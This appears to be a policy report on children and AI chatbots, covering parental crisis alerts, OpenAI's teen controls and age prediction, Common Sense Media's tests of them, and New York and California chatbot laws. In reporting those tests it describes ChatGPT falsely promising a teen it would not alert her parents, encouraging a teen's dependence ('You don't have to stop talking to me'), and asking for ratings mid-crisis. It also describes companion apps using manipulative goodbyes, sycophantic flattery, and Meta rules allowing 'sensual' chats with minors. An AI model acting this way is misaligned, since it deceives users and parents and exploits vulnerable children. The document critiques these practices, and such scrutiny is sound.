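Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) also covers younger children. Its March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12, although ChatGPT's terms set a minimum age of 13. Of the children who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. They made up about 32% of all the children surveyed, far above Pew's 12%, but the two surveys asked different questions, and Common Sense Media's included children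 who had done so only once. A quarter of the children who had discussed such things with AI said it sometimes understood them better than most people do.

In a press release that May, Common Sense Media (2026) said that more than half of American teenagers regularly chat with AI companions. Pew's 16% makes this hard to believe unless "companion" includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. Even the lower figures amount to a very large number of children, and their parents often don't know. *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots* reports that 51% of the parents in Pew's survey said their teenager used chatbots, and that over a quarter were unsure.

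### The interest of someone who is still growing up

Reflective interest is harder to apply to Lena than to an adult, because even with time, information and a clear head she would still judge as a 15-year-old. Her values are still changing, partly because of whom she talks to. If she confides in a chatbot for two years and at 17 calls it the best friend she has had, we can't easily tell whether that is evidence that she chose well or only an effect of the choice. Kirk and colleagues raised this problem for adults, but an adult can usually compare life with the chatbot to a settled life before it.

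The chatbot may influence what kind of adult Lena becomes, so it is hard to judge it by what she will think at 30. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should protect the choices a child will want to make later. Applying this rule doesn't require predicting who Lena will become. A chatbot that takes up the evenings in which she might have learned to make friends limits her later choices more than one that helps her with chemistry, whatever she says about either.

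Somebody still has to apply the rule, and most societies give the job to parents, who usually know the child best, care most about her, and live with the results. They also have less to gain from her screen time than the company does. But parents hold this authority for the child's benefit, so they are not principals in the way a customer is. A father who wants to read his daughter's messages to find out whether she is gay is using the authority for his own ends.

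Parents' authority also shrinks with age. In *Gillick*, a 1985 case about contraceptive advice, Britain's House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to treatment without her parents if she understands enough to decide. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has signed but not ratified, ties parents' guidance to the child's "evolving capacities". A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old can therefore have different claims to secrecy. Common Sense Media found no difference in how ChatGPT treated accounts registered at those two ages.

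### Should the chatbot tell her parents?

The first reason to tell them is that children often don't tell adults themselves. In the Common Sense survey, 17% of chatbot users had seen something from a chatbot that they felt wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age, and only a third of those children had told a trusted adult. If Lena is in danger, her mother can take her to a doctor, remove dangerous objects and sit with her through the night, none of which a chatbot can do. The harm may also be irreversible.

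The case for not telling anyone is that Lena may be confiding in the chatbot only because she believes nobody else will find out. Vilcarino (2026) reports in *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* that many young people ask chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful experiences online, some of them sexual. A boy being blackmailed with a photograph may fear his father's anger more than the blackmailer, and if he expects the chatbot to report him, he may not ask anyone for help.

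Child-rights and medical bodies have accepted part of this argument. In 2021 the UN committee that oversees the Convention advised that parents' monitoring of a child's digital life should be proportionate and suit the child's growing capacities. It also said that children should not need parental consent to use online counselling services. The American Academy of Pediatrics has long supported confidential care for adolescents. But these rules protect a teenager who talks to a trained adult, and a counsellor who learns that Lena is in serious danger will normally break confidence. If a chatbot keeps her secret, there may be no responsible adult who knows about the danger.

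So the disagreement is mostly about the threshold. Let p be the chance that Lena is in serious danger. An alert brings a benefit B if she is, and a cost C if she isn't, because she will stop confiding in anyone. An alert does more good than harm when

pB > (1 − p)C

With invented values of B = 100 and C = 5, that means any chance above about 5%. Let h be the chance that the parent who gets the alert is dangerous to her, and suppose that such a parent does as much harm as a good one does good. The expected benefit is then (1 − 2h)B. If one home in ten is unsafe, the threshold rises only to about 6%, so a company that sets one rule for everybody could almost ignore the problem. But if Lena has said things that put the chance at one half, the expected benefit is zero and no degree of danger justifies telling that parent.

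The alternative in that case is to tell someone else. A 16-year-old could name an aunt or a school nurse in advance, as adults can name a friend. This has a risk too, since a man who is grooming a girl would want to be the adult she names. A company could reduce the risk by allowing only people with a professional duty to protect children, though it would have to check who they were.

### What the companies built

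OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Two weeks earlier, Altman (2025) had written in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that some of the company's principles were in conflict. He put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, according to CADE's *OpenAI explains approach to privacy, freedom, and teen safety*, and said the company might contact parents or the authorities if a minor was at imminent risk.

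The controls work by linking a parent's account to a teenager's. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that either side can send the invitation and the other must accept. The parent can then set quiet hours, switch off voice mode or memory, and stop OpenAI from training on the teenager's conversations. The teenager can't change these settings while the accounts are linked, but can unlink the accounts at any time, and the parent is then notified. The link ends when the teenager turns 18.

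When OpenAI's systems detect a possible crisis, trained staff review it and may notify the parent by email, text or phone alert. OpenAI announced the system in *Presentem el control parental* (2025), saying it would rather send some false alerts than stay silent. The alert names the type of concern but includes no messages. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025), the company wanted parents to know enough to start a conversation while respecting the teenager's privacy. In July 2026 it began notifying parents when it bans a linked account over violence, and in September it added alerts about eating disorders.

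Because some children don't give their true age, OpenAI began predicting users' ages in January 2026. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as general topics, the times of day when someone uses ChatGPT and the age of the account. Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed accounts that appear to belong to someone under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens, which has tighter limits on content and no romantic language (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Adults misclassified as minors can verify their age.

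In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat, and it phased in the ban over the following weeks. Giving up that usage is some evidence that engagement was not the company's only motive, though it was facing lawsuits at the time. A ban removes the question of alerts because there is no conversation to report. But it also takes companions away from children who had grown attached to them, and it works only if the company can tell who is a child.

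Meta's case is different because the company had permitted the behaviour in writing. Reuters reported in August 2025 that internal guidelines allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. It then said it would train its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Torney (2025), of Common Sense Media, told a Senate committee in the weeks after the report that Meta AI and other chatbots posed "unacceptable risks" to minors. Because the guidelines allowed these conversations, Meta can't blame them on a reward signal alone. But the guidelines don't show whether their writers wanted to keep children chatting longer or were careless in deciding what the chatbots must refuse.

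### A contact that adults choose for themselves

In May 2026 OpenAI offered adults a similar service, which it describes in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026):

| | Parental controls | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| User | Aged 13 to 17 | Adult |
| Who starts it | Parent or teenager | The user only |
| Who gets the alert | One linked parent or guardian | One adult the user picks |
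| What can set off an alert | Serious self-harm concern, possible eating disorder, account ban over violence | Serious self-harm concern |
| Warning to the user first | OpenAI's help page describes none | Yes, with suggestions for reaching out |
| Power over the user's settings | Yes | No |
| Who can end it | Either side | Either side |

With Trusted Contact, a man who knows that he hides his bad spells can decide on a good day who should hear about the next one, so the alert carries out his own earlier instruction. In a comment OpenAI published with the announcement, the chief executive of the American Psychological Association praised it for helping people choose someone in advance "while preserving their choice and autonomy". He was speaking about adults, but his reason applies to many 16-year-olds as well.

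Parental controls are also self-binding when a teenager gladly links her account with her mother's, but they are her mother's rule if she accepts because her mother is standing next to her. The warning in Trusted Contact would help in either case by giving her a chance to speak first, and Lena's mother would probably rather hear it from Lena.

### Do the controls work?

Parents have to find the controls before they can use them. In Pew's survey, at least about a fifth of the teenagers who used chatbots had a parent who didn't say they did. Children can also use ChatGPT without an account, so there may be no account for a parent to link. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media says it has learned, mainly from experience with social media, that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Many teenagers also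 get around blocks. Common Sense Media found that 44% of teenagers who use AI had had a tool blocked or banned, and 59% of those switched to a personal device.

The most detailed test of ChatGPT's parental controls is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent account, and posed as teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. They disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly from the start, but no parent account received an alert.

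OpenAI replied that accounts must stay linked for about three hours before alerts can reach a parent, and it added this to a help page. Common Sense Media found that it had linked some of the accounts for longer than that and others for less. It doesn't say how many were in each group. The delay may explain many of the failures but probably not all of them. A parent who links accounts because she is worried tonight would get no alerts for about the first three hours.

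Longer tests gave better results. Over several weeks before the August launch, testers used an older linked account to send 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis referral. They received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first such prompt. On another account after the launch, 251 such prompts also brought two alerts, both within an hour. The ratio of alerts to prompts is a poor measure, because parents would not want an alert for every prompt. But the alerts omitted the time of the conversation, and no more came as the crisis talk continued.

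Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. Two working accounts can't establish this, since the new ones also differed in price plan and in how long they had been linked. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* discloses that the group's institute for youth safety takes money from industry. OpenAI rejects the findings as unrepresentative and, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*, says its aggregate data show hotline information appearing more often to under-18s over the period. An alert log that included delays and false alarms would answer the question better than either side's statement.

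The test also shows how hard it is to define a correct alert. One of the four invented teenagers had lost her mother and lived with an abusive father. The testers counted the lack of an alert in her case as a failure, although an alert would presumably have gone to her father. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention checking whether a teenager's home is safe, though the company's reviewers may consider this.

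The chatbot told another teenager with a linked account that it would not contact her parents, even though alerts were on. This is worse than either openness or secrecy, because she confides in the chatbot because of a false promise while her mother relies on alerts that may not come. Neither would agree to this arrangement if she knew about it.

Age prediction did no better. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and, over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, talked about middle school, locker combinations and starting puberty. The chatbot acknowledged that it was talking to a 13-year-old, but no account was moved to the teenage version. OpenAI says that it needs more than a user's own statement to decide on an age, and that some protections apply in the meantime. Accounts with only a week's history may also be unusually hard to judge.

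### Disputes within the family and conflicts with the company

Lena and her mother would disagree over the alert whoever ran the chatbot, even a charity. School counsellors face the same dispute between children and parents over who decides what is good for the child, and better training signals can't settle it.

The company has a stake in that dispute. If teenagers leave a chatbot that alerts their parents, the company keeps more users by staying silent, and it can describe that silence as respect for privacy. But a company that mainly fears lawsuits would alert parents too readily, at the expense of the user it is supposed to protect. Parents sue over deaths, while a teenager whose father beat her after an alert is less likely to find a lawyer.

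One test of whether a company cares about a teenager's privacy is what it does when privacy conflicts with its own interests. OpenAI trains on teenagers' conversations unless the parent or teenager opts out. During one simulated psychotic episode, ChatGPT asked the user to compare two replies to help test a new version, and an hour into a conversation about disordered eating it asked for an App Store rating. These prompts benefit neither parents nor children. OpenAI probably didn't intend them to appear in a crisis, but it benefits from the data and ratings, so they are closer to an operator–user conflict than anything in the dispute over alerts.

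The clearest sign of such a conflict is how ChatGPT responded when teenagers were attached to it. When testers described a threat from another person, such as a stranger online or an aggressive brother, ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult. It rarely did so when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. When one tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it partly validated the concern, then said, "You don't have to stop talking to me". This may have an innocent explanation, since a model that learned to be gentle with embarrassed teenagers might say the same, and OpenAI's published rules forbid encouraging dependence. But OpenAI has now been told about the pattern, so that explanation will be harder to believe if the pattern persists, as with companion apps' replies to goodbyes.

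Age checks also create a conflict between children and adult users. Suppose that 10,000 accounts registered to adults include 500 that belong to minors. A strict system finds 400 of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, or 475 people, who must then prove their age. A lenient one finds 150 minors and wrongly flags about 48 adults. Many adults would reasonably prefer the lenient system, because they don't want to send identity documents to use a chatbot. OpenAI also has a reason to prefer it, since flagged adults may leave and the company shows no ads to users it believes are under 18. In 2025 OpenAI promised to take the strict approach and apply teenage settings whenever it was unsure of someone's age.

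Homework involves all three views. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT guides a pupil through problems instead of solving them, but the pupil can get the answer by deleting a short tag from the message. When the tag was deleted in the test, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI says it made the feature flexible on the advice of experts and teenagers. A boy with work due in 15 minutes wants the answer tonight but may also want to have learned the mathematics by June, so part of the conflict is his own. His parents want him to learn it. The company has offered them a setting that lets them believe he is doing the work himself, while he goes on using the chatbot for whatever he likes.

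## How chatbot statutes and the FTC classify the harm

New York and California have each passed two chatbot laws since 2025. None of the laws explains why chatbots harm people, but the remedy a legislature chooses usually fits one explanation better than the others. For example, requiring a notice makes sense if people are being fooled, while requiring an audit makes more sense if the company can't be trusted to check itself.

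### The first laws: notices and crisis protocols

New York's Article 47, in force since 5 November 2025, protects adults as well as children. Operators of AI companions must tell users that they are not communicating with a human, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). They must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The other main duty, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, is to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service.

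The notice treats the harm as deception. It helps someone who believes a person is typing the replies, but most users already know they are talking to software. In experiments by Cheng and her colleagues, flattery worked just as well when people knew it came from an AI. The governor's office also presented the notice as a limit on engagement, listing the repeated notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use" in an announcement republished by Flack Broadcasting. The limit is weak, since someone who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every night sees the notice once a night.

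The crisis protocol requirement treats the harm as a safety defect, like a missing guard on a machine. The operator must add a protocol whether it left one out to save money or by oversight.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar core requirements. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, and to have a crisis protocol for all users. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind them every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

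From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A company that detects danger well will report more referrals than a careless rival with the same users, and may look worse as a result.

An earlier version of SB 243 went further. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it would have banned giving users unpredictable rewards, as slot machines do, and required regular third-party audits. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and other trade groups opposed the bill at that stage. Both provisions assumed that an operator might profit from keeping people hooked, and neither is in the final law. The summary in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) still describes the bill as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but the final law mostly covers disclosure and crises.

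### Adam's Law

California's governor signed another chatbot law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. It protects only children, and most of its duties take effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) includes provisions that fit nearly every explanation of the harm.

Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This is a standard of good service, like one we might apply to a teacher, and it would bind even a company that gained nothing from flattery. Other items on the same list make more sense if the operator has something to gain. The chatbot must not discourage a child from taking breaks, suggest the child needs to return often, or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going.

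The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. They turn off push notifications and memory between conversations, with some allowance for stored chats at 16 and over, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. The daily limit covers all of one operator's companion chatbots, so a child with accounts at three companies could still talk for six hours a day. A 17-year-old whose parent won't link an account can't change the defaults. Legislators have therefore let parents decide, on the child's behalf, how much a child uses these chatbots.

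If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It may notify the parent only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child it is doing so. Lena, the 15-year-old who asked a chatbot to keep her self-harm secret, would be warned if the company notified her mother, as adults are under OpenAI's Trusted Contact. The company could instead offer her the crisis line and not tell her mother.

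However, under a separate section, an operator that knows from a child's conversations that she has seriously harmed herself must notify a parent "if practicable". This section doesn't repeat the exception for dangerous homes. If Lena's father is abusive, a company might have to either interpret "practicable" as allowing an exception or send him the notice.

The audits come closest to treating the harm as a conflict of interest. Every two years, an outside auditor whose pay can't depend on the result must check whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them. The first audit of existing chatbots is due by 2029. But the auditor checks compliance with this law, which doesn't require a company to keep usage targets out of its launch decisions. An audit might not have caught the problem in April 2025, when OpenAI gave its metrics more weight than its own team's doubts.

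Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are also exempt from the audits. The audits therefore cover OpenAI, Google and Meta but probably leave out most of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, including those that most often tried to keep users from leaving.

The operator's state of mind affects only the size of the penalty. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a chatbot's flattery affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million for negligence and $150 million for an intentional violation. A child who has suffered actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress, so becoming a little worse at taking criticism would not qualify.

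SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminders. According to GovBuddy, most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. If the deletion follows that rule, children will have neither the old reminders nor the new protections for the first half of 2027.

### New York's ban on flattery

New York's Article 48, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors, including any output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy with the user" (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

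New York's rule is broader than California's because its wording covers sycophancy as well as praise, and sycophancy in ordinary use includes agreeing too readily. If a boy tells a chatbot that his friends all secretly hate him and it agrees, it hasn't praised him, so California's clause on flattery wouldn't apply, but New York's might.

California also requires reasonable measures, whereas New York prohibits a feature that produces flattery "at any point" in an interaction. Suppose a chatbot sends minors a million replies a day and flatters them in one reply in 10,000. In California, that low rate would be good evidence of reasonable care. In New York, it could mean 100 violations a day, each with a civil penalty of up to $25,000. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, and the attorney general is unlikely to seek $2.5 million a day, but a company can't defend itself simply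 by showing that it tried hard.

New York's rule therefore applies equally to a company that misread its ratings and one that wanted the extra visits. Only one of the twelve features mentions engagement, and it covers outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". An operator can easily comply because it usually writes the guardrails itself. If a company has no safety rule against coaxing users to stay, a chatbot that replies to a goodbye with "before you go, I want to say one more thing" overrides no guardrail. The attorney general would also need training records to prove what a company had optimized, since the reply doesn't show it.

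Governor Kathy Hochul described the problem more bluntly than the statute does. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* reports that, at the signing, she said the new law built on an earlier one whose message to technology companies was, "We will not allow you to monetize our children's mental health."

The remedies fit her description better than the list of features does. The attorney general can make a company give up the profits from a violation and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. In the earlier example, a more flattering model brought in an extra $500,000 a year and seriously harmed 100 people, few of whom might win a lawsuit. Under Article 48, the state could take the $500,000 even if none of them sued. That alone wouldn't deter a company that expects to be caught only half the time, because its expected gain would still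 be $250,000. Adding $500,000 in penalties, the maximum for twenty violations, would reduce the expected gain to zero, and a larger penalty would turn it into a loss.

Article 48 also voids any contract term that waives liability for a violation or shifts it to the user. OpenAI has cited its terms of use in its defense against the Raines, but it couldn't rely on such terms to avoid a penalty under the article.

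Unlike California's time limits, New York's bans don't let parents switch a feature back on. The state has decided that no minor should have a chatbot that claims to be a friend, even if the child's parents think it helps.

### What each duty assumes

| Duty | What it treats the harm as | Article 47 (New York, 2025) | SB 243 (California, 2026) | SB 1119 (California, mostly July 2027) | Article 48 (New York, 2027) |
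|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Deception | All users | Users who might be misled, and known minors until SB 1119 deletes the extra duty | Children, repeated in long chats | No claims to be human, for minors |
| Crisis protections | Safety defect | All users | All users | Children, with alerts or a direct line to help | No promotion of self-harm, for minors |
| Ban on flattery | Poor service to the user | None | None | Disproportionate praise, for children | Flattery or sycophancy, for minors |
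| Limits on engagement | Operator's conflict of interest | None beyond the notices | Break reminders for known minors, until deleted | Time limits and no pressure to return, for children | No engagement that overrides guardrails, for minors |
| Audits | Operator's conflict of interest | None | None | Every two years, for larger operators | None |
| Parental settings | Question of who speaks for the child | None | None | Defaults that only a parent can change | None |

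Some duties belong in more than one row. A break reminder restrains the operator, but it also helps a user who wants to stop and keeps forgetting. A company that never meant to prolong conversations might still offer one, as OpenAI says it does.

None of these laws imposes a duty of loyalty like the one Lange proposed. An operator can still choose between two lawful versions of its chatbot based on which one brings people back more often.

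### Is ChatGPT a companion?

Each of these laws applies only to products that meet its definition, and ChatGPT is the hardest and most important product to classify. Article 47 covers only systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship. A system meets the definition in New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) only if it remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted emotional questions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes anything "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

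ChatGPT has a memory and will talk about a user's marriage for months, but OpenAI can argue that it designed and marketed a general assistant. In commentary published by Mondaq, a law firm reads the definition as also including chatbots that act as companions, whatever their makers intended. On that reading, ChatGPT's friendlier personalities weaken OpenAI's position, but the question remains open.

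Whether SB 243 covers a chatbot depends on what the chatbot can do. The law applies to systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls this definition slightly broader than New York's because it leaves out memory and unprompted questions. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says that unless a chatbot is exempt, its purpose doesn't determine whether the law applies. Another firm, Crowell & Moring, warned that the wording might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants.

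ChatGPT very probably qualifies. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes like customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT for much more than that. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, which is good evidence that ChatGPT can meet social needs. SB 1119 uses the same definition, so it would also apply to the version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

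Article 48 covers nearly any conversational system, so ChatGPT clearly falls under it. The exceptions for research, technical help and customer service apply only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics. A bank's chatbot that discusses only accounts is therefore exempt, but the article covers a homework helper that will also chat about football, and the talking toy rabbit if it answers children freely.

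### Other states and Congress

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. In June, MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) described a wider shift in New York from regulating the developers of AI to regulating how people use it. Washington state's 2026 law targets engagement more directly, restricting techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as excessive praise or a show of distress when the child tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues had found such displays of distress on popular apps a year earlier.

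The main proposal in Congress is the GUARD Act, which Republican Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025 with bipartisan support. It would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is not human and has no professional credentials. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or commit violence, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

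The ban's sponsors blame the companies' motives. Hawley said at the committee meeting that "no amount of profit justifies" the destruction of families (Medill, 2026). His Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, said in remarks published by his office that nobody could trust technology companies to have a conscience. But a ban also makes sense if the companies are merely careless, or if no company yet knows how to build a companion that is safe for a child. A ban rules out improving the product for minors, including those it might help.

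The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 and reported it to the full Senate on 11 May (U.S. Congress, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, 2026). Both chambers must pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, or its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues expect that the states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

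Other federal bills have stalled or remain unfinished. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists a CHATBOT Act and a bill on AI toys among the measures the committee approved. The committee also approved the Kids Online Safety Act, which covers online platforms more generally and would create a duty to take reasonable care against harms that include compulsive use. In June the House passed its own package by 266 votes to 117, replacing the duty of care with a requirement to have reasonable policies, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. A company that follows a reasonable written policy might satisfy the House version even if its product still keeps children online against their wishes.

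### The FTC's study

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The FTC (2025) acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it conduct broad studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. An order therefore does not mean that a company is suspected of breaking the law.

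The FTC's published list of questions begins with how the companies "monetize user engagement". Tech Policy Press reports that they must also explain how they develop and approve characters, and how they measure, test and monitor for negative effects. DLA Piper (2025) adds that the FTC asks in its orders for detailed data on user engagement and internal governance.

These are the right questions for distinguishing bad measurement from a conflict of interest. If a company said it had tested for emotional dependence and released the version that scored worse because people used it more, the FTC would have the evidence that outsiders lack. If it said it had never tested for dependence, the FTC could ask why. The FTC study's main weakness is its choice of companies. Of the five companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues found to use manipulative farewells, only Character.AI belongs to a company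 in the study.

The companies had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land, but DLA Piper notes that the FTC often takes years to review the answers, write a report and approve its release. The orders do not establish what any company did. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also conducting a wider probe of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. That probe is separate from the chatbot study, so it isn't evidence that the study found wrongdoing.

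If the FTC sued over sycophancy, it would not have to prove a motive. Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Flattery that users mistake for objectivity is hard to avoid. The FTC would have more trouble proving a substantial injury, since most of the experiments measured attitudes after a single conversation.

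### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general warned thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI, that their chatbots' "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might already violate state law. They asked the companies to test for such outputs before release, allow independent audits, and separate revenue goals from safety decisions.

The attorneys general asked for tests, which address bad measurement, and for the separation of revenue from safety, which addresses a conflict of interest. Their last request is close to Lange's proposal to keep engagement teams apart from those that shape the model. It goes further than any of the four statutes, but the attorneys general can enforce it only by showing that a company broke an existing law, which several states are now trying to do in court.

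### Vague words and free speech

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that New York's wording leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A chatbot that tells a girl her essay is good may be flattering her or telling the truth. If a company can't tell which replies will get it sued, its safest choice is to praise nobody. That would leave the user in the earlier invented example worse off, since she did best with one unit of praise and gained nothing from a reply with none. New York's attorney general may write regulations under Article 48 and could use them to define flattery. California's phrase "disproportionate to the context" is also imprecise, but it allows praise that a child has earned.

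New York's other bans may hinder candour and safety. Article 48 forbids chatbots from framing replies as their "personal opinions", so a chatbot that tells a boy "I think your plan will fail" might violate it, although frankness is the usual remedy for sycophancy. The company could train it to write "This plan has three problems" instead.

The law also bars the chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. This is meant to stop chatbots from exploiting a child's secrets, but read literally, it also bars them from using that information to detect that a child's despair has deepened over a week. California avoided this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its restriction on memory.

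The trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Meta, says the vague language in New York's law may violate the First Amendment (Stieber, 2026, *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*). Courts normally uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content only if the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Protecting children is a compelling interest, but a ban on all opinions will be hard to defend as narrow. New York could argue that a chatbot's trained habits are features of a product. Judge Conway partly accepted that argument in *Garcia*, but her order doesn't bind other courts.

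If a court struck down the clause on flattery, the rest of Article 48 would probably survive, because the legislature made its provisions severable. Duties that don't regulate what the chatbot says, such as time limits and audits, are the most likely to survive a challenge. They also best fit a conflict of interest, but New York's law includes neither time limits nor audits.

### Children who lose useful tools

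Tech:NYC also argues that companies may respond by cutting minors off from tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. The Business Council of New York State said in May that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports. Ambrose, who writes for a technology-policy think tank, also fears that inconsistent state rules will make compliance harder but do little to protect children. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

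New York's statute allows a company to offer minors a tutor that explains fractions without claiming to be their friend, but the company may decide that excluding minors is cheaper than building and defending one. California makes that choice easier, because an operator that bars children must check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but escapes most of the other duties. Character.AI has already barred minors from open-ended chat. OpenAI shows no ads to users it believes are under 18, so teenagers on its free plan bring in little money for now.

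California's time limits could also interrupt useful work. Unless a parent had changed the setting, a pupil would reach the daily limit after two hours, whether they spent them revising chemistry with ChatGPT or talking to a chatbot playing a boyfriend. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that session length alone doesn't distinguish time that helps a person from time that harms them.

### Adults

The bans on flattery protect minors, but many of the people in the lawsuits were adults. Bowen Wan was 31. If she had lived in New York, the operator's duties to her under Article 47 would have been to tell her that the chatbot wasn't human and to respond if she mentioned suicide or self-harm. Neither duty covers bad advice about epilepsy medication, which her parents say she needed protection from, or delusions, which were the main problem in Stein-Erik Soelberg's case.

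Legislators have reasons to limit chatbot protections to minors. Adults can object that the state should not decide how warmly a chatbot may speak to them, as #Keep4o users did when OpenAI made a similar decision. Courts are also more willing to accept limits on speech when they protect children.

However, New York's law also affects some adults through its age rules. An operator may provide the banned features only after using an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor, and it can't just accept a user's claim to be over 18. Until then, it must treat the user as a child. Engadget notes that companies must offer at least one way to prove age that doesn't rely entirely on government ID. California similarly lets an operator skip age checks if it gives all users the protections for children.

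The EFF, a digital-rights group, objects to the GUARD Act's age checks because they tie chatbot use to a person's real identity and may shut out people without ID or bank accounts. Under New York's law, an adult who refuses an age check can still use the chatbot, but it isn't allowed to flatter him. Refusing could help someone who knows that late-night praise is bad for him commit to avoiding it, since he would have to complete an age check before the chatbot could flatter him.
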